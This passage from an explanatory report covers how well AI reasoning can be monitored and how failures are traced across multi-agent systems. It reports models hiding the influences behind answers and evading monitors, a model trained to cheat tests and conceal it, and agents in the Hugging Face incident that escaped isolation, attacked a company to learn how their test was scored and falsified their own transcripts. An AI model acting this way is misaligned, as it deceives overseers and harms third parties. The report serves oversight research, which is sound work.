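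All 15 models stated it less often when the evidence came through a tool than through a user message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated it less often when given raw material than when given a plain summary. Instructing them to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four.

Gema and colleagues then gave a monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, the prompts and answers from the largest model in each of eight families, with and without the chain of thought. They scored the monitor on how reliably it rated a tailored answer above an untailored one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the chain of thought, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The chain of thought added 0.010 to 0.019 to the score when the evidence came from the user, but they detected no benefit when the evidence came through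 a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained a little from the chain of thought in every condition.

A second judge from another company found the same pattern, though it counted more statements of tailoring for every model. The experiment tested one prewritten tool call at a time and did not test handoffs between agents. If handoffs work the same way, a chain of thought would be least informative about the material that passes between agents, which is where the error entered in the refused loan.

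### Reasoning that the model cannot do without

METR's result supports a more general claim, which Bürger and colleagues attribute to Emmons and colleagues (2025), that a monitor should be able to rely on a model's chain of thought when the model needs it to reach its answer. On this account, earlier failures occurred when a model could answer without a chain of thought, so the text was a justification added afterwards.

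Bürger and colleagues tested the claim on tasks that are hard without a chain of thought, including diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis straight away. For each fact, they sampled at least a thousand chains of thought with the fact in the prompt and a similar number without it, then compared how often the diagnosis was correct.

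The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never included either as a reason. The model needed the chain of thought to reach the diagnosis, so it was not a justification added afterwards.

The model might still have reasoned its way to a shortlist and used the patient's sex only at the end, to choose from it. To test this, the researchers took a chain of thought written without the fact, inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer, and measured how much the answer changed. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the other entry. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention the fact.

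*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that this can happen when hidden information biases a series of small choices. Each choice looks plausible, so a reader searching for a logical gap finds none. The essay also argues that a model could not carry out complex scheming through such nudges. Bürger and colleagues likewise expect monitoring to work when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the matter in question. Using METR's complex clues plausibly required this, while using a patient's sex does not. The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has yet located the boundary between the two kinds of case.

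Bürger and colleagues tested models with at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark suggesting that monitors do worse when a hint acts mainly on the final answer than when it shapes the steps before it.

### Uses of the text in a dispute

A chain of thought is most useful to an investigator as a source of leads. If the document agent's text mentions the matching surname, the supplier can change the surname on the statement and run the agent a few hundred times. If the agent then uses the label "transfer" much less often, the surname affected its choice. The reruns provide the proof, but people might not have thought to try them without the text.

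The text can also be evidence that an agent did something that takes many written steps, such as working around a blocked action. If an agent writes out a plan to skip a required approval and then skips it, that would justify an investigation and perhaps a suspension. Relying on the agent to report itself would be risky. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour on cases from Guan and colleagues' test suite. When the tool was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that an external judge had flagged, and none of the serious ones.

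The absence of a factor from the written reasoning is poor evidence that it didn't influence the decision. A lender's agents could produce a thousand chains of thought that never mention an applicant's sex and still treat men and women differently. The thyroid experiment found this kind of unstated influence. To rule it out, the lender would have to compare decisions on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

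The lender should not copy the chain of thought into the refusal letter as its reasons, because the tests described here give rates over many runs and cannot establish that the text behind one decision matches the computation. The lender can state and check its 40% cap and the income figure it used without relying on that text.

Published tests may also not describe the model a supplier is running. Davies and Bearman consider five indicators necessary. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, though at least one of the three companies has reported each indicator. OpenAI disclosed that monitorability decreased substantially with GPT-6 Astra.

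Those who reject written reasoning as an explanation would have a weaker case if large models reliably named small influences, such as a patient's sex, without also naming things that had no effect. Their opponents assume that complicated conduct leaves a readable record. That assumption would be in doubt if a model carried out a long plan that it could not manage without a chain of thought, and a capable monitor with the full text noticed nothing wrong. One well-documented case of this kind would weaken their position more than any number of hints that models used without mentioning.

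## How design choices make reasoning more or less visible

The company that builds a model partly determines how much of the model's reasoning people can read. It decides how much the model computes between written tokens, what training rewards, and who may see the text.

### More computation for each token

An ordinary language model passes its internal numbers through a stack of layers once for every token it writes. The number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before writing each token. To compute more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there, so hard problems tend to produce long chains of thought.

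A looped model sends the numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the token. Engineers also call this design recurrent depth. It gives the model more room for latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation carried out in internal numbers and not written as text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, calculate how many layers the numbers effectively pass through for each token:

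effective depth = layers used once + (number of loops × layers in the loop)

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and normally loops through all of them four times, which gives an effective depth of 192. Suppose checking a year of deposits took 150 sequential steps, one per layer. A model that used its 48 layers only once per pass would need four passes and would have to write at least three intermediate tokens, while the looped model could finish the check before it wrote anything.

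The loops share one set of parameters, so a company can make a model deeper without making it larger. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. Each extra pass takes more computing, but a model that writes fewer tokens may cost less per answer. If the estimate held for large models, a company could avoid any opacity that looping adds by building a model about 38% larger to match the performance.

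However, looping may matter less than depth. The same post argues that a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model used once. But loops are easier to add later than layers. Researchers have run one experimental model, Huginn, with 64 loops.

Wang and colleagues tested whether extra loops make reasoning less readable. They ran two small Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight sets of questions. Each question came with information that could sway the answer, such as the correct option presented as the user's guess. They scored the chains of thought with the same monitorability formula as in the hint tests.

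The researchers also repeated the questions with an instruction to keep quiet about the information. Under that instruction, the scores fell on three of the eight sets as the loops increased. The smaller model's results were:

| Questions | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores stayed fairly stable on the other five sets. Changes in the models' accuracy did not explain the declines. Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable.

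Extra depth can therefore reduce what the text reveals, at least when someone has asked the model to hide something, but a looped design does not necessarily make a model less readable. The study is weak evidence about large commercial models. The two Ouro models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and eight loops is twice their default. Ouro was also the only open family the researchers found that reasons well and lets users vary the number of loops.

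Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns about a bigger change, in which agents communicate through internal numbers instead of text. In the refused loan, an investigator could find the missing €800 because the document agent handed over a written summary. If it had handed over a list of numbers, the handoff would have been as hard to read as the model itself.

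### What training rewards

Developers train reasoning models by giving them tasks and rewarding good results, and some may be tempted to penalise bad reasoning too. Suppose the document agent's supplier penalised every chain of thought that mentioned a payer's surname. The agent could avoid the penalty by ignoring surnames or by using them without mentioning them, and the supplier could not tell from the text which it had done. Davies and Bearman, citing Baker and colleagues (2025), warn that such penalties pressure models to hide bad intentions rather than change what they do.

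Training a model to be brief can also remove useful text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for reaching correct answers in fewer tokens. Another model rated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from 0 to 4 on how legible it was and how much of the necessary reasoning it included. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

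They then tried to undo the loss with a further round of training, which rewards a chain of thought for making the output more predictable. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The software calculates how likely an output is after its own chain of thought, and compares this with its average likelihood after all the chains of thought for that prompt:

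reward = log(likelihood after its own text / average likelihood after all the texts)

Suppose the document agent writes four chains of thought about a deposit. The label "transfer" has a probability of 0.8 after the first chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward for the first chain is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the label were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help anyone predict the label. For longer outputs, the software divides the result by the number of tokens.

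The training focuses on the least informative three-quarters of the texts. It also penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given text change too much, to reduce the benefit of inventing a private code.

On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost score. The loss of readability was therefore partly avoidable.

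A second experiment started with a small model that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests and conceal it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Answers that honestly passed | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other answers that it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating would fall from about 850 to about 170 cases per 1,000 answers. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

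These results show that training can restore readable reasoning as well as erode it. But the reward measures whether a text predicts the output, and a text can do that without naming every cause. If the document agent wrote that irregular payments are transfers, a reader could predict the label correctly without learning that the surname had influenced it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its chain of thought.

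### Reasoning that outsiders cannot see

Regulators can inspect a readable chain of thought only if they have access to it. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first public reasoning model, o1-preview, and providers often show users a summary instead of the raw text.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company hid the model's reasoning from customers mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. If customers could read it, the company would have more reason to train the model to write acceptable reasoning, which carries the risk described above. A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Davies and Bearman add that reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

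The main reason given for hiding the reasoning text from the public is that doing so keeps it informative for the company's own monitors. This is a plausible argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against showing the text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, since nobody has to train the model on the auditor's opinion of it.

Outside testers have had uneven access to models' reasoning. Several developers gave METR raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, states that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw raw reasoning. It also found that, on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's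 programming interface provides to users were missing.

Limited access could also hamper an investigation of the refused loan. If the document agent's supplier rents a model from a developer that provides only summaries of its reasoning, the supplier cannot give the lender the raw reasoning, even if it wants to.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It ran Guan and colleagues' test suite with monitors that saw the chain of thought alone, the model's actions and final outputs alone, or both.

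A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most text lengths, and a monitor that saw everything also generally did worse. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them.

Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed. It remained on two kinds of task, including health questions that came with a patient's opinion. The added information changed Astra's answers, but Astra wrote a reason that looked independent of it. An investigator would find such a chain of thought harder to deal with than an empty one, because nothing about it looks incomplete.

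OpenAI also measured how well the models can control their reasoning. It gave them a problem and a harmless instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase letters. A low score is better, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. AISI ran its own version of the test. It also measured how difficult a mathematics problem the models could solve without written reasoning. It expressed difficulty as the time a person would need for a problem that the model solves half the time.

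| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed the instruction (AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

AISI warns that the last figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that control became much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning, and that people could generally still understand Astra's text despite its compressed style.

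When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model succeeded more often than its predecessor. It did not avoid detection on the mathematics tasks, which OpenAI had chosen because they require long written reasoning. This fits METR's finding that complicated work leaves traces in the text. However, as models do more without writing, fewer tasks will require long written reasoning and leave these traces.

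OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model respects security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors all of Astra's tool use. It concedes that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misconduct. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new evidence that its models are safe, but it gives no figure for the limit.

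### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Shortly before the release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique used to improve Astra's performance would also make less of its thinking visible. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth and reported that OpenAI had used it in part of the model.

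Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed a looped design. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues replied that the company had limited looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki wrote in a public post that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The system card's monitorability section mentions architectural changes but doesn't describe them.

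Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Kahn reports that several other experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

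Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected more specifically that Pachocki's statement about depth would still be true if Astra had an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily raise. He asked whether such a setting exists, and whether Astra's ability to reason without text is a large jump. AISI's mathematics result suggests that it is. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt calling it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed to solve hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning.

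A factor of two in depth may also be less reassuring than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites earlier experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers let a model solve problems twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the depth would allow problems about six times as long. The post says this estimate is uncertain and that loops probably add less than new layers do. It still describes Pachocki's figure as reassuring overall, because a model of that depth must write out its reasoning on complex tasks.

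Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He agreed that monitoring is getting harder, but for reasons that do not depend on architecture. He later listed three: models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, they can do more without writing anything down, and their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. This last cause applies especially to multi-agent systems, because their agents work by exchanging messages.

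The two sides had co-written a position paper 14 months earlier, in which around forty researchers called the ability to monitor chains of thought new and fragile (TNW, 2026).

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement does not cover Astra's jump in ability without written reasoning, which Pachocki attributes to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Outsiders cannot check either explanation without details of the architecture. The public evidence so far shows that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but not how much looping contributes to this.

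Reports from other companies suggest that the problem extends beyond one design. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called monitoring its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging compared to past models". The company also said that the model's chain of thought remains legible and informative, and that the model does not spontaneously obscure it. It found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal lengths of text. Anthropic reported a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1. Each company tested its own models with its own methods, so these statements are not enough to rank the three.

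### Five things that developers could report

Davies and Bearman consider five indicators necessary, and these would make such changes visible and easier to compare. They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and gave all three companies the same marks.

| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Audit of the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified third parties | Partial for all |
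| Naturalness | An average rating, from 0 to 4, of how easily a person can follow the text | Partial for all |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, each aimed at a different way in which the text can mislead | Partial for all |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial for all |
| Uplift | How well monitors do with the chain of thought, with actions alone, and with both | Full for all |

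A company typically received a "partial" mark for reporting on a single subject or method, for publishing results in a research paper instead of a system card, or for giving summaries instead of raw data. Uplift results are not comparable even among companies with full marks, because the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures.

The indicators came from 21 candidates. Davies and Bearman explain that, for an earlier version of the paper, Davies scored each candidate from 1 to 5 for qualities such as how informative it is and whether outsiders can verify it, and his co-author at the time, Oliver Guest, reviewed the scores. The scale defines only its end points, and the scores were largely one person's judgment, so the exact ranking means little. Architecture details scored lower than access to the text. The paper still includes them because a looped model might keep producing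 a chain of thought while depending on it less, and a regulator with access only to the text could easily miss that change.

The audit covers only what the companies have published, mostly from their own private tests. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating it with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification body. They also acknowledge that disclosure might not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI released Astra despite heavy criticism of its report on the model.

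The indicators also describe one model at a time. In the refused loan, the lender would need them from three suppliers. Even if every model had good results, the lender would not learn from them that €800 had disappeared from the summary between the first agent and the second.

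## Whether an outcome can be traced through many agents

Even if every model in a system wrote honest, readable reasoning, someone investigating a bad result would still have to work out which agent caused it, and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. For the refused loan, a person with all three traces could do it in minutes. It is much harder in larger systems, and sometimes there is no single answer.

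### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failure by what would have prevented it. They imagine correcting one agent's mistake at one step of a failed run. Everything before that step stays the same, and the agents act correctly from then on. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

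Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A run can contain several decisive errors, so the definition selects the earliest.

The refused loan involved 20 relevant actions. The document agent made 14 calls to extract text and handed over its summary at step 15. If that summary had given the true income, the lender would have approved the loan. Someone who knew the true income could also have secured approval at step 18 by changing the policy agent's "fail" to a "pass". But the decisive error is the document agent's summary, because it came first and the policy agent calculated correctly from the figure it received.

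The definition of a decisive error covers only steps in the run, so an investigator who looked only for that error would not examine the lender's earlier decision to give the policy agent a summary instead of the bank statements.

The rule for choosing among several errors also affects who gets the blame. Suppose the lender adds a fourth agent to check every summary against the statements, and it lets the faulty summary through. Under the earliest-error rule, the document agent is still responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mistake as recoverable until the agent meant to catch it fails to, so its rule would blame the checking agent. An engineer may want to repair both agents, but in a dispute between two suppliers the choice of rule could decide who pays.

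### When no single agent is to blame

Now suppose the policy agent also made a mistake and used an outdated policy with a 30% cap. Repayments would still total €1,000 a month.

| | Current cap, 40% | Outdated cap, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True income, €2,900 | 34%, pass | 34%, fail |
| Reported income, €2,100 | 48%, fail | 48%, fail |

The wrong income and the outdated cap were each enough to cause the refusal, so correcting only one of them would not have changed the outcome.

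Published definitions give different results in this case. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that once the error is corrected, the later steps go right, so their rule picks out the document agent. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead rerun the later steps after each correction. The policy agent would presumably use the outdated cap again, the lender would refuse the loan again, and no step would count as decisive. This ambiguity would remain even if an investigator had a perfect record of events and fully understood every model.

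### How often software finds the error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built the first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When, which they published in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web. Software assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, which is more elaborate.

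Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then asked language models to find the error in each log by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and found the right step 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One's longer logs, no method found the right step more than 9% of the time.

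A shortage of labelled failures had held back better methods, and *AgenTracer* describes two ways to produce such failures automatically. The first starts from a failed run. A language model given the correct answer proposes a small repair to each step in turn, and software reruns the steps after it, until a repair leads to success. The second starts from a successful run and corrupts one step. If the run then fails, the corrupted step must be the decisive error.

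This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which the researchers used to train a small model to find errors. The model outperformed much larger general-purpose models on Who&When. Feeding its diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%, so the diagnoses were useful to engineers even though many must have been wrong.

Long logs remain a problem because irrelevant text distracts the model that reads them. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a filter called DuoTrace. The filter learns what steps in successful runs look like and scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is. It then passes the most unusual fifth, with the steps directly before and after them, to a language model to judge. DuoTrace improved all six methods tested, by an average of 11.2 percentage points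 for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7 for identifying the step.

| Method | Test set | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original results, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer's trained model | Who&When | 63.6% | 32.1% |
| Best method with DuoTrace, 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Outputs only | TraceElephant | 54% | 17% |
| Complete records | TraceElephant | 66% | 30% |
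| Complete records and reruns | TraceElephant | 67% | 33% |

Step-level accuracy on Who&When has more than tripled in a little over a year, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. Even so, the best method using DuoTrace found the right step in only 31% of the hand-designed system's failures, which are probably closer to those of a real product. DuoTrace also depends on errors looking unusual. In the refused loan, the document agent's summary was a short, tidy statement of a plausible income, so the filter might well discard it.

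### Complete and partial records

The lower half of the table comes from TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. It contains 220 failures from three systems, one of which is a single coding agent with separate modules for planning and using tools. Who&When's logs contain only what each agent wrote, while TraceElephant's also include what it received, its instructions, the raw results of its tool calls and the system's design.

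For the refused loan, an output-only log would contain "monthly income €2,100" and then "affordability, fail", followed by a refusal. None of these entries looks wrong. Someone could find the error only by comparing the first entry with the bank statements that the document agent received.

When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 17%. Complete records therefore gave a gain of 13 percentage points, which they report as a relative improvement of 76%. Most of the gain came from the inputs. They also examined Who&When and judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

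This part of the opacity is designed, because ordinary software can save everything an agent receives, though this requires storage and involves some loss of privacy. A supplier that saves the inputs but discloses only the outputs is imposing the opacity itself.

With complete records, the software still missed 70% of the decisive steps. This is weak evidence of an inherent limit, because people had managed to label the same failures, and DuoTrace shows that better methods can find more errors even in partial records. Some of the remaining disagreement may have no technical solution, because a program cannot agree with every expert when experts with the full record disagree about which step was decisive. The experts who labelled TraceElephant's failures initially scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

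The main results also depend on the investigator knowing the correct answer. Without that knowledge, accuracy fell from 66% to 59% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 26% in identifying the step. In the refused loan, the applicant is most likely to supply the missing fact, since she knows what she earns.

### Grading responsibility

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, reject the assumption that a single agent must be responsible for an outcome. Their system, designed mainly for groups of robots controlled by AI models, builds tracing into every message. An agent signs each message, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect the message should have. The software stores these messages in a tamper-evident record.

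After a bad outcome, the software follows the citations backwards and discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different, and tests the result by rerunning the system. Each message in the set receives a grade:

ρ = 1 / (messages in the set + other messages held fixed for the test)

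In the version of the loan example with two mistakes, changing either message alone would not have prevented the refusal, so the smallest set contains both. Nothing else has to be held fixed, so each agent receives a grade of ½. In the original version, all three agents would receive a grade of 1, because a different message from any of them would have prevented the refusal. The grades measure involvement and need not add up to one.

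Blaming every agent involved would wrongly blame the policy and decision agents, which correctly handled the information they received. Du and Chen therefore ask separately whether each agent broke a duty registered beforehand. If the lender had required every summary to account for all deposits, the document agent's summary would have broken that rule. If the agent had listed the €800 as excluded transfers, it would have followed the rule but still been wrong, and Audita would have found no agent culpable.

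Du and Chen prove that this gap is unavoidable as long as agents that follow the rules can make honest mistakes. In that case, no rule that a program checks from the record alone can clear every compliant agent and also catch every harmful error. Findings of culpability also depend heavily on the choice of rules. When Du and Chen changed only the duties in a set of incidents and kept the causes fixed, the finding changed in 69.8% of the incidents.

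Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of agents that solved school mathematics problems, after deliberately adding faults. In 138 of 145 bad outcomes, an agent that made an error shared responsibility with the agent whose job was to combine the answers. Audita's grades had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to name a culprit. But Du and Chen defined both the duties and the method for calculating the true grades, so the comparison favours a system built on the same definitions. An older method for dividing credit did better than Audita on the weakest of the three models they tried.

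Another of their tests is easier to interpret. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, the language models named a culprit every time, although the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita never named one. A regulator who used a language model to assign blame would therefore need to confirm that someone was responsible.

Audita's guarantees hold only if the whole system is exactly repeatable and agents influence each other only through the recorded messages. A lender that rents its models cannot make the system exactly repeatable, so repeated runs give only statistical support.

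### Tracing built into the text

Sometimes no record survives because someone has copied an agent's text into an email or a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the hidden statistical patterns tested in *Auditable Agents* work then. Before an agent writes a token, its software uses the agent's secret key and the preceding tokens to shuffle the vocabulary, then makes some tokens slightly more likely in a pattern specific to that agent.

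An auditor who holds all the keys scores each token against every agent's pattern and averages the scores over a moving window:

f(t, a) = average score for agent a over the w tokens starting at position t

The auditor assigns each passage to the agent with the highest average and marks a new passage where another agent's average becomes the highest. The auditor can then reconstruct the order of the agents' passages. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the reconstructed sequences scored between 0.91 and 0.95. The patterns did not measurably reduce accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, though Nian, Cao and colleagues tested this on only one small model.

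When researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When's logs, the system using recovered names achieved 45% to 65% of the accuracy it had with the original names. This is useful when there would otherwise be no attribution, but heavy rewriting removes the patterns used to recover the names.

The method works better on a long report assembled from several agents' paragraphs than on a figure such as "€2,100", because a pattern hidden in word choice needs alternative wordings and a figure has almost none.

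### Traces split between companies

In the refused loan, the lender's records begin when the summary arrives. They show no mistake by any agent, because the decisive error happened at the document agent's supplier. To find it, an investigator would have to match the lender's log with the supplier's, and the two may identify the same application by different numbers, use clocks that disagree and keep entries for different lengths of time.

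The lender can still do part of the work alone. It can ask the applicant for her bank statements, correct the income in the stored summary and rerun its two remaining agents. If they approve the loan, the lender knows the summary caused the refusal. But it still does not know whether the supplier's model misread the payments or the supplier's text-extraction tool garbled them, and it cannot rerun either without the supplier's help.

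Audita's citations would make a missing part of the trace easier to spot. The policy agent's message would cite the summary, and the summary would cite the text of the statements. If the supplier deleted that text, an auditor would see that it was missing and who had written it. Audita reports responsibility as a range when evidence is missing, so the deletion could change the document agent's grade from 1 to "between 0 and 1", but not to 0.

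All three suppliers would have to sign messages in the same format and agree in advance on their agents' duties. Each has a reason to refuse, because the record might later be used to hold it liable. Hidden patterns in the text require less from the suppliers, who only have to give their keys to a trusted auditor and can keep their logs private.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by giving tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks, some of them impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for information about how the test was scored.

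At first, neither company had the whole story, because Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had the records of the attackers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

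OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine those records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at the company, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought.

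Most transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The researchers therefore had AI agents search the transcripts, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

The reconstruction depended on matching each message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. To find out how much was missing, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 random messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board and contained a little over 90% of the activity itself.

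This was enough to follow influence from agent to agent. One agent started the main board on 8 July and later suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found some on 10 July and shared them. The next morning it made a breakthrough that others quickly reproduced, and the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A separate agent coordinated much of the earlier work on cheating. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments from it, directly or through others.

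It is much less clear which agent caused the attack. If the agent that started the main board had done nothing, another might have started one instead, since other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier and similar boards had appeared since May. Testing this would mean rerunning thousands of agents for days and risking another attack.

Some likely causes also lie outside the transcripts. OpenAI launched the agents together and gave them access to shared software, and it had trained the main model while earlier agents were already using a message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and that doing so could take weeks or months.

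### What remained uncertain

Some agents had tried to falsify the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one tool call, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but they could not rule out better-hidden changes, or that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a system on which the board's software ran. This weakens the case for relying on records of conduct alone, since an agent with enough access can tamper with the record of its own actions.

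The AI agents that analysed the transcripts were another source of doubt. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were studying. All ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

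The investigation therefore gives a fairly reliable account of how many agents took part and when, but its accounts of what individual agents did are less certain. The researchers could do it only because one company held nearly all the transcripts. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to a hundred companies, the researchers would have needed an agreement with each one before they could match the messages to their authors.

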